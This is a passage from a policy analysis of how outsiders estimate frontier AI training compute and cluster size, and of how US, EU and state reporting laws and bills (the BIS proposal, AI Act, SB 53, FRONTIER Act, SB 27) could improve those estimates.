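The audit covers only a sample of systems. Costa chose systems that were historically important or that had the records the planned forecast needed, and lists four known omissions. Nearly every closed system in the sample has a METR result, which suggests that those results influenced the choice. The share of all closed models without a compute estimate could well be higher or lower than 19 in 27.

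But the pattern of missing figures matters more than the exact share. As Costa points out, whether a model has a compute figure depends on whether its weights are open, who made it and when, so analysts can't treat the missing figures as random. A ranking of the ten largest models can include only those with an estimate. If closed developers stop providing the information needed to estimate compute, their models drop out of the ranking and smaller, better-documented ones take their places.

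Suppose, for example, that a dataset covers six years, with the same number of models each year, and that the compute of the largest models grows 5x a year. If the only models with estimates in the final year used a tenth as much compute as the largest models, the fitted rate falls to 3.6x a year. An analyst might then report a slowdown even though only companies' disclosures had changed.

The gaps also make some forecasts impossible to check. Epoch AI projected that around 30 notable models would have been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, up from one in February 2025. Outsiders can't tell whether the projection was close because there are no compute estimates for most of 2026's closed models.

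The seven systems with both figures are too few to show how ability depends on compute. Any line Costa drew through them would also reflect changes in data, algorithms and evaluation methods over the same years. METR has also revised its tests. Among seven systems measured on both versions, a doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. A trend that joined results from the two versions would therefore change slope even if progress were steady.

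### Late releases, unreleased models and revisions

A model normally enters the public record when its developer releases it, which can be months after training ends. OpenAI probably finished the main training run of GPT-4.5 in September 2024, five months before release. When training compute is growing 5x a year, it about doubles in five months, so the largest publicly known model may have used only half as much compute as the largest that exists.

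A delay between training and release affects the estimated growth rate only if the delay changes. If it grew from three months to six over two years of training runs, growth of 5x a year would look like 4.2x. Clusters have a similar problem because Pilz and colleagues usually dated a cluster from its first public mention, and they expect most of those dates to be a few weeks to a few months late.

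Some models never appear in public data because a company may abandon them, keep them for internal use, or use them only to generate training data for a smaller model that it does release. Epoch AI raises the last possibility and leaves open whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one. Either answer is defensible, but switching between them partway through a series will create a jump in the trend.

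Revisions can change past trends too. Epoch's collection of compute estimates for notable models since 2010 grew from 98 to 333 between its 2022 and 2024 studies. Epoch also changed its definition of frontier models from those that were unusually large compared with others released around the same time to those that were among the ten largest when released. In the same 2024 data, compute grows 3.7x a year under the old definition and 5.3x under the new one. The 2022 study had reported growth of 2.3x a year for its largest models from 2016 on, so part of the apparent acceleration from 2.3x to 5.3x comes from the change of definition.

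The safest way to compare an old forecast with a new one is to apply the same rule to both versions of the data. That requires dated copies of the database, like the one Costa saved for the audit, because the live version changes. For example, Epoch recently raised its figure for Colossus 2 by about a third, after it had published the 3.3x growth rate for the largest sites.

### Inferring model growth from clusters

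When there are no estimates of models' training compute, growth in computing capacity is the best available substitute. Pilz and colleagues compared the computing speed of company clusters with the speed needed for the largest known training runs. The speed needed had grown 3.4x a year and the speed of the leading clusters 3.0x, a difference that could be due to chance. Runs had also become about 1.4 times longer each year. Multiplying 3.0 by 1.4 gives compute growth of 4.2x a year, which matches Epoch's 2024 figure for frontier models since 2018.

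The largest site also limits how big a training run can be. Epoch now puts Colossus 2 at about 1.5 million H100e. If all of it worked on one model for 100 days, with 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilization, the total would be

(1.5 × 10^6) × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 × (100 × 86,400) ≈ 5 × 10^27 FLOP.

Extending Grok 4's compute at 5x a year to the end of 2026 gives almost the same number. To stay on that trend, a developer would have needed all of the world's largest site for more than three months, and would have had to finish in time to release the model by December. Colossus 2 wasn't that large for most of the year, so a release of that size in 2026 looks unlikely. A longer run, 8-bit arithmetic or several linked sites would raise the limit, although Epoch says developers have so far linked sites only for runs below the largest scale.

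Estimating what developers did is harder than finding the limit. Pilz and colleagues found that the leading clusters were typically about ten times as fast as the largest runs required. Dividing the limit by ten gives 5 × 10^26 FLOP, no more than Grok 4 used. But the ratio varies widely. Epoch's figure of 246 million chip-hours for Grok 4 equals 51 days on all 200,000 chips of the original Colossus, which leaves far less than a tenfold margin. The ratio can also change over time. In 2025, Epoch noted that companies kept building data centres at full speed while the compute used to train leading models grew more slowly than before. Estimates of training runs based on data centre construction that year would have been too high.

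Spending is a second indicator. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Epoch also estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 1.5 times as much computing each year. If the prices the two companies pay follow chip prices, Anthropic's computing is growing roughly 6x a year and OpenAI's 4.5x. Those rates could reflect training compute continuing to grow at around 5x a year, or inference expanding rapidly while training runs hardly grow.

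Longer training runs may soon stop contributing to compute growth. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and expects frontier models to reach that length around 2027, with an interval of 2025 to 2029. After that, training compute could grow only as fast as developers add computing power to each run.

Over a longer period, the supply of chips determines how fast developers' computing power can grow. The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Leading developers' computing power has grown faster than the total because they have taken a larger share of it, which Epoch AI points out can't continue indefinitely.

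Over four years, growth of 5x a year produces 16 times as much as growth of 2.5x a year. The five leading developers already used between 38% and 51% of the world's running AI computing at the end of 2025, so even taking all of it would increase their share by a factor of only 2 to 2.6. Most of the remaining sixfold to eightfold increase would have to come from giving final training runs a larger share of each developer's computing. At OpenAI, that share was perhaps a twentieth in 2025. Growth of 5x a year until 2030 is therefore possible, but anyone who forecasts it is also predicting a large change in how these companies use their chips.

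## What reporting laws and proposals ask for

Developers already know most of what outsiders have to estimate, including how many operations a run took, which chips it used and what they intend to train next. A law could require them to report this to a regulator. Several laws mention training compute, but nearly all of them use it only to decide which models and companies have to follow safety rules. A developer has to work out whether it is above the compute threshold, but usually doesn't have to tell anyone by how much.

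Laws also differ in when a developer has to file. Developers file periodic reports at fixed intervals, but file a notification only when a specific event occurs, such as a model passing a threshold. Periodic reports are better for tracking growth because they provide a record even for a quarter with no large training run.

### A quarterly report to the US government

The most complete design for a periodic report is a rule that the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). President Biden had ordered the department in October 2023, through Executive Order 14110, to collect information about "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons.

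The rule would have covered American citizens, permanent residents and organisations, including companies' foreign branches, as well as anyone located in the United States. They would have had to file if they did either of two things, or planned to within six months:

- conduct a training run of more than 10^26 operations;
- acquire, develop or come into possession of a cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second for AI training, and with links between its machines faster than 300 gigabits per second.

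BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and that answering its questions would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one person's work. Models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, had a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations, and BIS planned to cover them in a separate survey.

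Filings would have been due on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. Each would have covered the previous quarter and any plans for the next six months, so the April filing would have included everything planned up to 15 October. Because filings would have been due every three months but covered plans six months ahead, most large runs would have appeared in at least one filing before they started, provided the developer had planned them early enough.

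GPT-4.5 shows how much earlier a regulator could have learned about a model than the public did. OpenAI probably trained it between May and September 2024. If the rule had already applied and OpenAI had settled its plans by January, the run would have appeared in the filing due on 15 January 2024, more than a year before OpenAI released the model. The April filing would have listed it again as planned, and the July and October filings would have listed it as under way or finished.

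The filing would have been only an email identifying the activities. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to replace an incomplete answer, and seven days to respond to requests for clarification.

BIS's questions had to cover four topics: training activities and their security, who owned and held the model's weights, the results of red-team tests (in which testers try to make a model misbehave), and anything else relevant to safety or national security. The list doesn't include the number of operations in a training run or the number of chips. The executive order required owners to report each large cluster's location and total computing power, and *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty* (Egan, Simon and colleagues) reads the proposal as requiring locations for training runs too. BIS could also have asked for anything else it wanted,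 so it would probably have obtained good figures for training compute, but the proposal left this to a later questionnaire.

Under the proposal, a company that reported a large run or cluster and then had nothing new to report had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters before it could stop filing. A regulator could then distinguish a company that had trained nothing large from one that had forgotten to file.

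Forecasters outside government would have gained little directly, because the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law behind the proposal, keeps such answers confidential unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence. The penalties were small for companies of this size. According to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024), failing to comply could bring a fine of up to $10,000, less than half the price of one H100, or up to a year in prison.

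### How the two thresholds fit together

The proposal's threshold for clusters is related to its threshold for training runs. A cluster with a peak of exactly 10^20 operations per second, running at 35% utilization, reaches 10^26 operations in

10^26 / (10^20 × 0.35) ≈ 2.9 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 33 days.

Training would take 39 days at 30% utilization and 23 days at 50%. A company that owns such a cluster can therefore train a reportable model well within one quarter, so a regulator has good reason to want to know about the cluster before training starts.

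About 101,000 H100s have a combined peak of 10^20 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. The table shows how long clusters of various sizes would take to reach 10^26 operations and the EU's lower threshold of 10^25, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 35% utilization.

| Cluster | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 H100s | 13 days | 134 days |
| 101,000 H100s (the proposal's threshold) | 3.3 days | 33 days |
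| 200,000 H100s | 1.7 days | 17 days |
| 1.5 million H100e (Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2) | 5 hours | 2.2 days |

Both thresholds were necessary because a developer can train a very large model on a cluster too small to report by training for longer. GPT-4.5 may be an example. Its cluster probably had no more than 100,000 H100s, just below the hardware threshold at 16-bit speed, but the training compute calculated from that cluster is well above the threshold for runs. If the estimate from benchmark scores is right instead, neither threshold would have applied. The proposal didn't specify a number format for measuring peak speed, and at 8-bit speed about 50,500 H100s would have passed the hardware threshold.

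Both numbers came from the executive order, but Mayer Brown notes that BIS's proposal raised the required link speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which excluded clusters with slower networks.

The thresholds quickly became outdated. BIS wrote in 2024 that the threshold for training runs was higher than the compute used to train "all or virtually all models in use". Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 and Grok 4 have since each used more than four times that amount, and that the largest site could now reach the threshold in a weekend.

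### The 2024 survey and the end of the rule

The US government had already collected this kind of information once. On 26 January 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, dual-use foundation models. It needed no new rule because the Defense Production Act already allowed it to survey industries that matter to national defence. Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* notes that major developers and computing providers had responded by the time BIS proposed the rule.

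The September proposal would have turned this survey into a quarterly requirement. Companies that had already answered fully would have reported only additions and changes, so their January answers would have been the first entry in the series. Because those answers are confidential, outsiders can't use them to check the public estimates for that period, which would have been one of their most valuable uses.

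BIS took comments until 11 October 2024. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) describes a copy of the proposal collected in mid-November, which was still not final. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he told agencies to review everything they had done under the order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his own policy. There is no sign that Commerce finalized the rule.

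The revocation removed the instruction to collect quarterly reports but did not change the Defense Production Act. BIS had used that law for industry surveys long before the order, so the main obstacle to another survey in 2025 was probably political rather than legal.

### Laws in force

Among the laws now in force, the European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a compute report. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Under Article 52, the developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. A developer has to reserve chips for a large run months ahead and normally knows roughly how much compute it will take, so the notice may be due before training ends.

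The notice has to include evidence that the model meets the condition. Developers also have to keep technical documentation that states the training time and the computing resources used in training, for example as a number of FLOP. The Commission's AI Office can ask for these documents. None of the American laws below is known to make developers record a figure for training compute. But the Act doesn't require developers to publish their figure or send an updated one at regular intervals, and it has no equivalent of the Commerce proposal's hardware report. A company could buy a million chips without notifying anyone under Article 52 until it used some of them for a large enough model.

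These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but for models that were on the market before that date, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The Act allowed the Commission to start enforcing them on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

*Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) notes that California and New York both set their threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to "frontier models" above the threshold and has stricter requirements for "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue of more than $500 million. An earlier version set the revenue figure at $100 million and also required independent audits from 2030, according to a California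 Assembly committee analysis.

SB 53 requires a developer that releases a new frontier model to publish a transparency report with the model's release date, languages, intended uses and similar facts. The report doesn't have to include training compute. If readers know that the law required a report, they can infer that the model took more than 10^26 operations to train, but not how many more. A developer may also choose to publish the same facts about a smaller model, so a report alone doesn't show that a model passed 10^26 operations.

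SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, a summary of how they have assessed catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) gives the legal definition of such a risk, which involves a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The timetable is almost the same as in the Commerce proposal, but the summary covers risk, so a developer could comply fully without mentioning its chips.

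SB 53 requires transparency reports only for models above its compute threshold, so even a very capable model can be exempt. Many leading models probably are, including most of the Claude models from 2026, which Anthropic says took no more than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the law requires the state's Department of Technology to report every year, starting in 2027, on whether to change the thresholds, because more efficient training could put capable and risky models below them.

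New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of U.S. Rep. Lori Trahan (July 2026) groups Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws as closely related "frontier-safety statutes". It lists their subjects as transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. The list doesn't include regular reports of training runs or chips, and nothing suggests that New York or Illinois requires them.

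### Bills before Congress and the California legislature

The main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would create a national version of the state laws. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

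The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, also sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The duties then depend on the developer's revenue and AI spending. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

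Large developers would have to register with a new official at the Commerce Department and renew the registration every year. Registration would require only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. The official would publish a list of registered companies. Forecasters could infer that a listed company had at least started a training run above 10^26 operations and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development, but not by how much it had exceeded either figure.

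The bill would also require a summary of risks from internal use every three months, much like California's, and yearly audits of whether large developers follow their own safety frameworks. Very large developers would need an independent organisation to assess their safety measures at least every six months. The organisation could see any records it reasonably needed, perhaps including compute records, but the bill doesn't require it to report how much compute the developer used.

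The official could raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. Allowing only increases would be reasonable if the main danger were burdening ordinary companies as computing gets cheaper, but it is harder to justify when a leading developer can release most of its models in a year without passing 10^26 operations.

By contrast, the California bill AB 1, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December 2026, would lower SB 53's threshold for models to 10^25, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*. It would also place outside evaluators inside companies and strengthen enforcement. Most of these changes concern safety, but the lower threshold would bring many more models under the law.

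SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, addresses compute more than the other proposals do. Senator Josh Becker unveiled it on the same day as AB 1, and the legislature begins its main work on 4 January 2027. The bill's main purpose is to slow AI development. It would limit the share of computing that the largest developers can use for research and make them wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Regular information about how developers divide their computing would help the state set and enforce such a limit.

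Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors, describe it in detail in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026). The limits would apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months, counting computing and staff. They would start on 1 April 2027, but the bill leaves blank the maximum share for research and the length of the wait. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), Becker said the bill would cover the five fastest-moving laboratories but did not name them.

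The bill would require these developers to publish monthly "frontier visibility reports", subject to independent verification, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. The reports would describe the developer's most advanced models, the results of employee surveys (including how much AI speeds up employees' work), and how the company divides its computing. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* lists three uses for that computing: reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers.

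Monthly public figures would be a large improvement on what companies now disclose, but they would not describe individual training runs. At OpenAI, for example, final training runs took perhaps a twentieth of all computing in 2025, and a report under SB 27 could have included them in a single figure for research. Converting these shares into FLOP would require knowing the company's total computing. The published descriptions mention how developers would divide their computing, but not a list of chips, purchases or planned runs. SB 27 would also let each developer choose how to measure its computing, so the shares might not be comparable between companies.

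Federal law could override some of these state duties. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers about transparency on catastrophic risk, audits or incident reports. It is unclear whether this would cover a report on how a company divides its computing, and a court might have to decide. A separate discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would go further. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* reports that it would block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, which could affect California's new proposals. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) adds that it could also displace the three state laws that already cover frontier developers. Nobody had formally introduced the draft when California's legislators presented their bills.

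### How they compare

No known American or European law in force requires developers to regularly report both their training runs and their hardware purchases. The Commerce proposal would have required this, but it didn't take effect. Of the pending bills, only SB 27 would require regular reports on computing, and those would cover how developers use it, not what they buy or how large each run is.

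| Law or proposal | Who files | Trigger | Frequency | Training runs | Hardware | Future plans | Public or confidential | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS survey | Companies BIS identified | Receiving the survey | Once | Yes | Yes | Yes | Confidential | Sent in January 2024 |
| Commerce proposal | American companies and people, and anyone in the US | Run above 10^26 operations, or cluster above 10^20 per second with links over 300 Gbit/s | Quarterly | Yes, with details in follow-up answers | Yes, for large clusters | Next six months | Confidential | Proposed in September 2024, apparently never final |
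| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models | Model above 10^25 FLOP | Once per model, within two weeks | Yes, with compute in documents available on request | No | Only if the developer knows a model will pass the threshold | Notice and documents go to the Commission | In force, enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Model above 10^26 operations | At each release, with quarterly risk summaries from large developers | No compute figure | No | No | Release reports public, risk summaries confidential | In force since January 2026 |
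| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Above 10^26 operations in New York | After safety incidents | No known requirement | No known requirement | No known requirement | Safety plans public in New York | New York's takes effect in January 2027; a federal summary lists Illinois's as a statute |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers, with more duties for larger ones | Model above 10^26 operations, plus revenue and spending tests | Yearly registration and quarterly risk summaries | No compute figure | No | No | List of companies public, risk summaries confidential | In committee since July 2026 |
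| California SB 27 | Very large frontier developers | Model above 10^25 FLOP and more than $1 billion a year on frontier research | Monthly | Only within the share for research | Shares of computing by use | None described | Public | Introduced in December 2026 |

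## Which estimates a regular report would improve

A company that trains a large model normally has logs of which chips the run used and for how long. If it rents the chips, it also has bills for those hours. A report based on these records could correct most public estimates, but how much it helped would depend on which fields it included and who could read it.

### What each field would correct

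| Field | Estimate it improves | Error it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours, by type of chip | Training compute | Guesses about how many chips a run used, which ones, and for how long |
| Number format, utilization and achieved speed | Training compute | Guesses about utilization, and the factor of two from assuming the wrong format |
| Site, chip count by type, network links | Cluster size | Errors in converting power to chips, and guesses about how many chips can work on one job |
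| Purchases, deliveries and rentals | Chips owned and used | Wrong prices, double counting and guesses about each user's share |
| Planned runs and hardware | Short-term forecasts | The delay before the first public evidence appears |
| Unreleased and abandoned runs | Growth trends | The bias from counting only models that developers release and describe |

Reporting chip-hours would settle the disagreement over GPT-4.5's training compute. At 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, the estimate from benchmark scores (6.4 × 10^25 FLOP) corresponds to about 45 million H100-hours, and the estimate from hardware (2.6 × 10^26 FLOP) to about 184 million. If OpenAI reported 184 million hours, the smaller estimate could be right only if the chips had run at about 10% of their peak speed, which would be extremely low.

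The most useful extra field for converting chip-hours into FLOP is the speed each chip achieved, in FLOP/s, because the reader then doesn't need to know the chip's peak speed. Utilization is nearly as useful if the developer also reports the number format. Reports should also list post-training compute separately, because xAI's vague statement about it left Grok 4's total very uncertain.

The number of chips of each type is more informative about a cluster than its power is, as Epoch AI's revised estimate for Huawei's Wuhu site showed. The report would also have to describe the network, which satellites can't photograph.

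*A Framework for America's AI Future* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026) would require data centre operators to report the total energy and water used at each facility. Dividing a year's energy by 8,760 hours gives the average power, which outsiders now assume is 60–80% of capacity. Evaporative towers use far more water than air-cooled equipment, so the water figure might have prevented Epoch's mistake about the cooling at Microsoft's Wisconsin site, though neither figure would identify a facility's chips.

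Purchase and delivery records would improve estimates of who owns chips. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keep track of sales of American chips. But outsiders know less about who uses chips than about who owns them, so a record of how Google divides its chips among users would help more than a record of its purchases. The report form would also need separate entries for chips delivered, installed and running, because it is unclear which of these Amazon means by "landed" chips.

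Entries on planned runs would give officials some months of warning. Plans change, so these entries would become more useful after a few years, when officials could compare old plans with what happened. If developers usually start their largest runs three months late, for example, officials could allow for that.

Better estimates of released models can't correct for the runs that never become public. *The Closing Window* (2026), which argues for mandatory reports of AI capabilities and hardware stockpiles, warns that a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing it existed. Forecasters also add models to their trends late and leave out abandoned ones. A report that gave training dates for every large run would fix both problems.

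### An error budget for one training run

Some fields in a report would reduce the uncertainty much more than others. Suppose an outsider estimates a model's compute from hardware and training time, and could be wrong by a factor of 1.4 about the number of chips, 1.5 about the duration, 1.3 about utilization, and 1.3 about the mix of chip types, which determines the average peak speed. These factors are illustrative but realistic. For example, Epoch's usual error for a site's IT power is a factor of 1.4, and the typical utilization range of 30–50% extends a factor of 1.3 either side of 39%.

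When an analyst multiplies uncertain quantities, their errors add up on a logarithmic scale. If the four errors are independent, they are unlikely to all point the same way, so the analyst adds the squares of their logarithms and takes the square root:

√[(ln 1.4)² + (ln 1.5)² + (ln 1.3)² + (ln 1.3)²] = √(0.113 + 0.164 + 0.069 + 0.069) ≈ 0.64

e^0.64 ≈ 1.9

The combined uncertainty is therefore about a factor of 1.9 in either direction. The table shows how much uncertainty would remain as the developer supplied more figures from its logs, using as an example a model that outsiders estimate at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

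| What the developer reports | Combined uncertainty | Range for an estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.9x | 0.8–2.9 × 10^26 |
| Duration | 1.65x | 0.9–2.5 × 10^26 |
| Total chip-hours (number of chips and duration) | 1.45x | 1.0–2.2 × 10^26 |
| Chip-hours for each type of chip | 1.3x | 1.2–2.0 × 10^26 |
| Chip-hours for each type of chip, and achieved speed | About 1.1x | 1.4–1.7 × 10^26 |

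Without a report, nobody outside the company could tell whether this model had passed the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Reporting chip-hours for each type of chip would be enough to determine this. Reporting utilization alone would reduce the combined uncertainty only from 1.9x to 1.8x.

Some uncertainty remains in the last row because engineers count operations in different ways. For DeepSeek-V3, the largest defensible total is about 25% higher than the smallest, a range of roughly 1.1x either side of the middle. Specifying the counting rule on the form would remove most of this uncertainty, though a developer could still leave out part of a run or put it in the wrong category.

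The calculation also assumes the outsider knows the number format. A twofold uncertainty about the format would raise the total uncertainty from 1.9x to 2.6x.

The errors may be correlated. An outsider who assumes that every chip in a cluster worked on one run from start to finish will probably overestimate both the number of chips and the duration. If all four errors were in the same direction, the estimate would be off by a factor of about 3.5 (1.4 × 1.5 × 1.3 × 1.3). Other errors partly cancel. For example, an outsider who estimates the chip count from a building's power and assumes chips that are too old will overestimate the number of chips but underestimate the speed of each.

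### What regular filing adds

A single accurate report would give the level of compute but not its growth. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) distinguishes measurement, which reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which means repeating the measurement over time. The paper compares monitoring to how governments track inflation.

If developers answer the same questions on the same dates, even imperfect answers are useful, because a constant error doesn't affect the growth rate. A developer that later fixes its counting method will need to recalculate its earlier figures too, or the correction will look like growth.

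Regular reports would also show when no large training run took place. In public data, a quarter without a large run looks the same as a quarter in which companies disclosed nothing.

Developers will sometimes find mistakes in old filings, and the rules should encourage them to disclose those mistakes. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan for federal regulation from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would penalize knowingly false statements but protect companies that correct their own errors in good faith. Officials should keep both the original and the corrected figures, because the size of past corrections indicates how far to trust the latest filing.

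ARI's quarterly reports would cover how far companies have automated their AI research, so they wouldn't provide a record of training runs. Companies would have to give measures that an auditor can check, such as the share of compute devoted to autonomous work, and could add their own estimates, such as the equivalent hours of human research, only as a supplement. The same rule would suit compute reports well.

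One-off notifications, like those under the EU's AI Act, can reach officials sooner than a quarterly report, but they don't provide a series of figures over time. BIS's industry surveys don't either. Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* (2024) points out that nobody has to respond until BIS issues a survey, whereas the Commerce proposal would have made filing automatic. Voluntary disclosure is even less regular, since a company can stop at any time, as AI21 Labs did.

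A quarterly report may come too late for sudden developments. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* therefore recommended that BIS also request reports between the regular dates. ARI would combine quarterly filings with a notice within four business days of a material change, much as American securities law does for listed companies. BIS would then be able to follow the trend in compute from the quarterly filings and learn of sudden changes from the notices.

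### Who would see the figures

Confidential reports would improve officials' forecasts but not public ones. Other parts of government might also learn little from them. IAPS asked BIS to set criteria for sharing safety and security information, and suggested that BIS might become a clearing house for it.

Some proposals favour public disclosure. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, want companies to include a standing section on AI in their annual reports and to report AI incidents as they occur. They would also reverse changes made in 2012 that let large private companies avoid public reporting. But companies would have to disclose only what matters to their investors, which may not include the compute used for one model. A Senate measure described by Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, would have the Federal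 Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. This would help forecasters only if the requirements covered compute.

ARI proposes a compromise in which filings stay confidential but the government publishes an aggregate report every year. Confidentiality is harder to protect this way when only a few companies file. If there were two filers, each could subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's exactly. Totals for computing capacity would be fairly safe with five filers. Epoch's estimates for the five leading developers at the end of 2025 add up to 6.1 million H100e. If a regulator had published that total, OpenAI could have subtracted its own 1.74 million and learned only that the other four had about 4.4 million between them.

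Totals for training runs would reveal much more. There might be only one run above 10^26 operations in a quarter, and the published total would then be the size of that run. Officials could instead publish the number of runs in each of several wide bands, such as 1–3 × 10^26 and 3–10 × 10^26 operations. A forecaster who placed each run at the logarithmic midpoint of its band would be off by a factor of at most about 1.8. That is slightly better than the 1.9x in the error budget, and the counts would include unreleased models.

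Officials could also delay publishing the figures. If training compute grows 5x a year, a figure published after a year would describe a run about a fifth the size of the newest ones, so competitors would gain less from it. Forecasters could still use it to test their methods. For example, if hardware-based estimates for 2025 turned out to be 30% too low on average, forecasters could raise their estimates for 2026.

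The Defense Production Act may allow BIS to release combined results, despite the Act's confidentiality rule. According to the Federal Register notice, BIS uses its industry surveys to benchmark companies' performance and raise awareness of declining manufacturing capabilities, which would be difficult if it released no such results.

### The case for collecting reports, and the objections

Whittlestone and Clark argued that governments without good information about AI would be surprised by it and respond with hurried, imprecise laws. They suggested that monitoring who uses large amounts of compute could show early which companies were likely to develop highly capable systems. Compute is also practical to monitor. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists among compute's advantages that it can be detected and quantified and that its supply chain is concentrated.

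Mandatory reports go further than Whittlestone and Clark proposed, though, because they didn't want governments to have privileged access to companies' internal information. They suggested estimating compute from research papers, which was reasonable in 2021, but closed developers now publish too little for that. Fist and colleagues conclude that policymakers are poorly equipped to measure and forecast the pace of AI progress. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, an article about similar proposals, calls public disclosure about AI development practices minimal.

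Besides informing restrictions on AI, the information would help BIS judge whether the government should stimulate development. For that purpose, BIS wanted to know how many American companies were developing large models or had the hardware to do so.

Industry groups objected to several parts of the Commerce proposal, in part out of concern for trade secrets. A competitor that knew a model's chip-hours and benchmark scores could judge how efficiently the developer trains, and a list of planned runs would reveal the developer's strategy. *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024), from CCIA, a trade association for computer and internet companies, asked BIS to state explicitly that reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests, as did the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024). An exemption would be easy to add, since the proposal already treated the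 answers as confidential. The form could also leave out a model's design and training data. Heim and Koessler argue that outside parties such as cloud providers can verify how much compute a developer used without revealing proprietary details.

Keeping the data secure is harder. SIIA, a software industry association, pointed to recent breaches of government-held information in its *Response to RIN 0694-AJ55* (2024) and criticized the plan to collect filings by email. Encrypting an attachment and sending the password in a separate email gives little protection once someone has broken into the inbox. SIIA wanted an isolated system with strict access controls, and wanted BIS to collect no more than national defence required. These changes are sensible, but a database of every large cluster and the next six months of plans would still attract spies. Deleting old plans would reduce the risk,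 but officials could then no longer compare them with what happened.

All three groups said that BIS had underestimated the cost, and they may well be right. But even if each company needed ten times the hours BIS expected, that would be less than the work of two full-time employees. At $200 an hour, it would cost about $670,000 a year, or 0.14% of what Epoch thinks xAI spent on training Grok 4. SIIA also worried about start-ups, but BIS expected the thresholds to cover only well-resourced technology companies.

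Much of the work of filing would have little to do with compute. The Chamber listed the teams that would have to contribute, including the teams for computing infrastructure, AI models, safety testing, forecasts of customers' needs, and legal advice. A form limited to chips, runs and plans wouldn't need the safety testers. But some supporters of the rule wanted the reports to cover more. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, the Future of Life Institute asked BIS to expand the quarterly reports to cover safety practices and test results more fully. Collecting computing figures every quarter and safety information less often might satisfy both sides.

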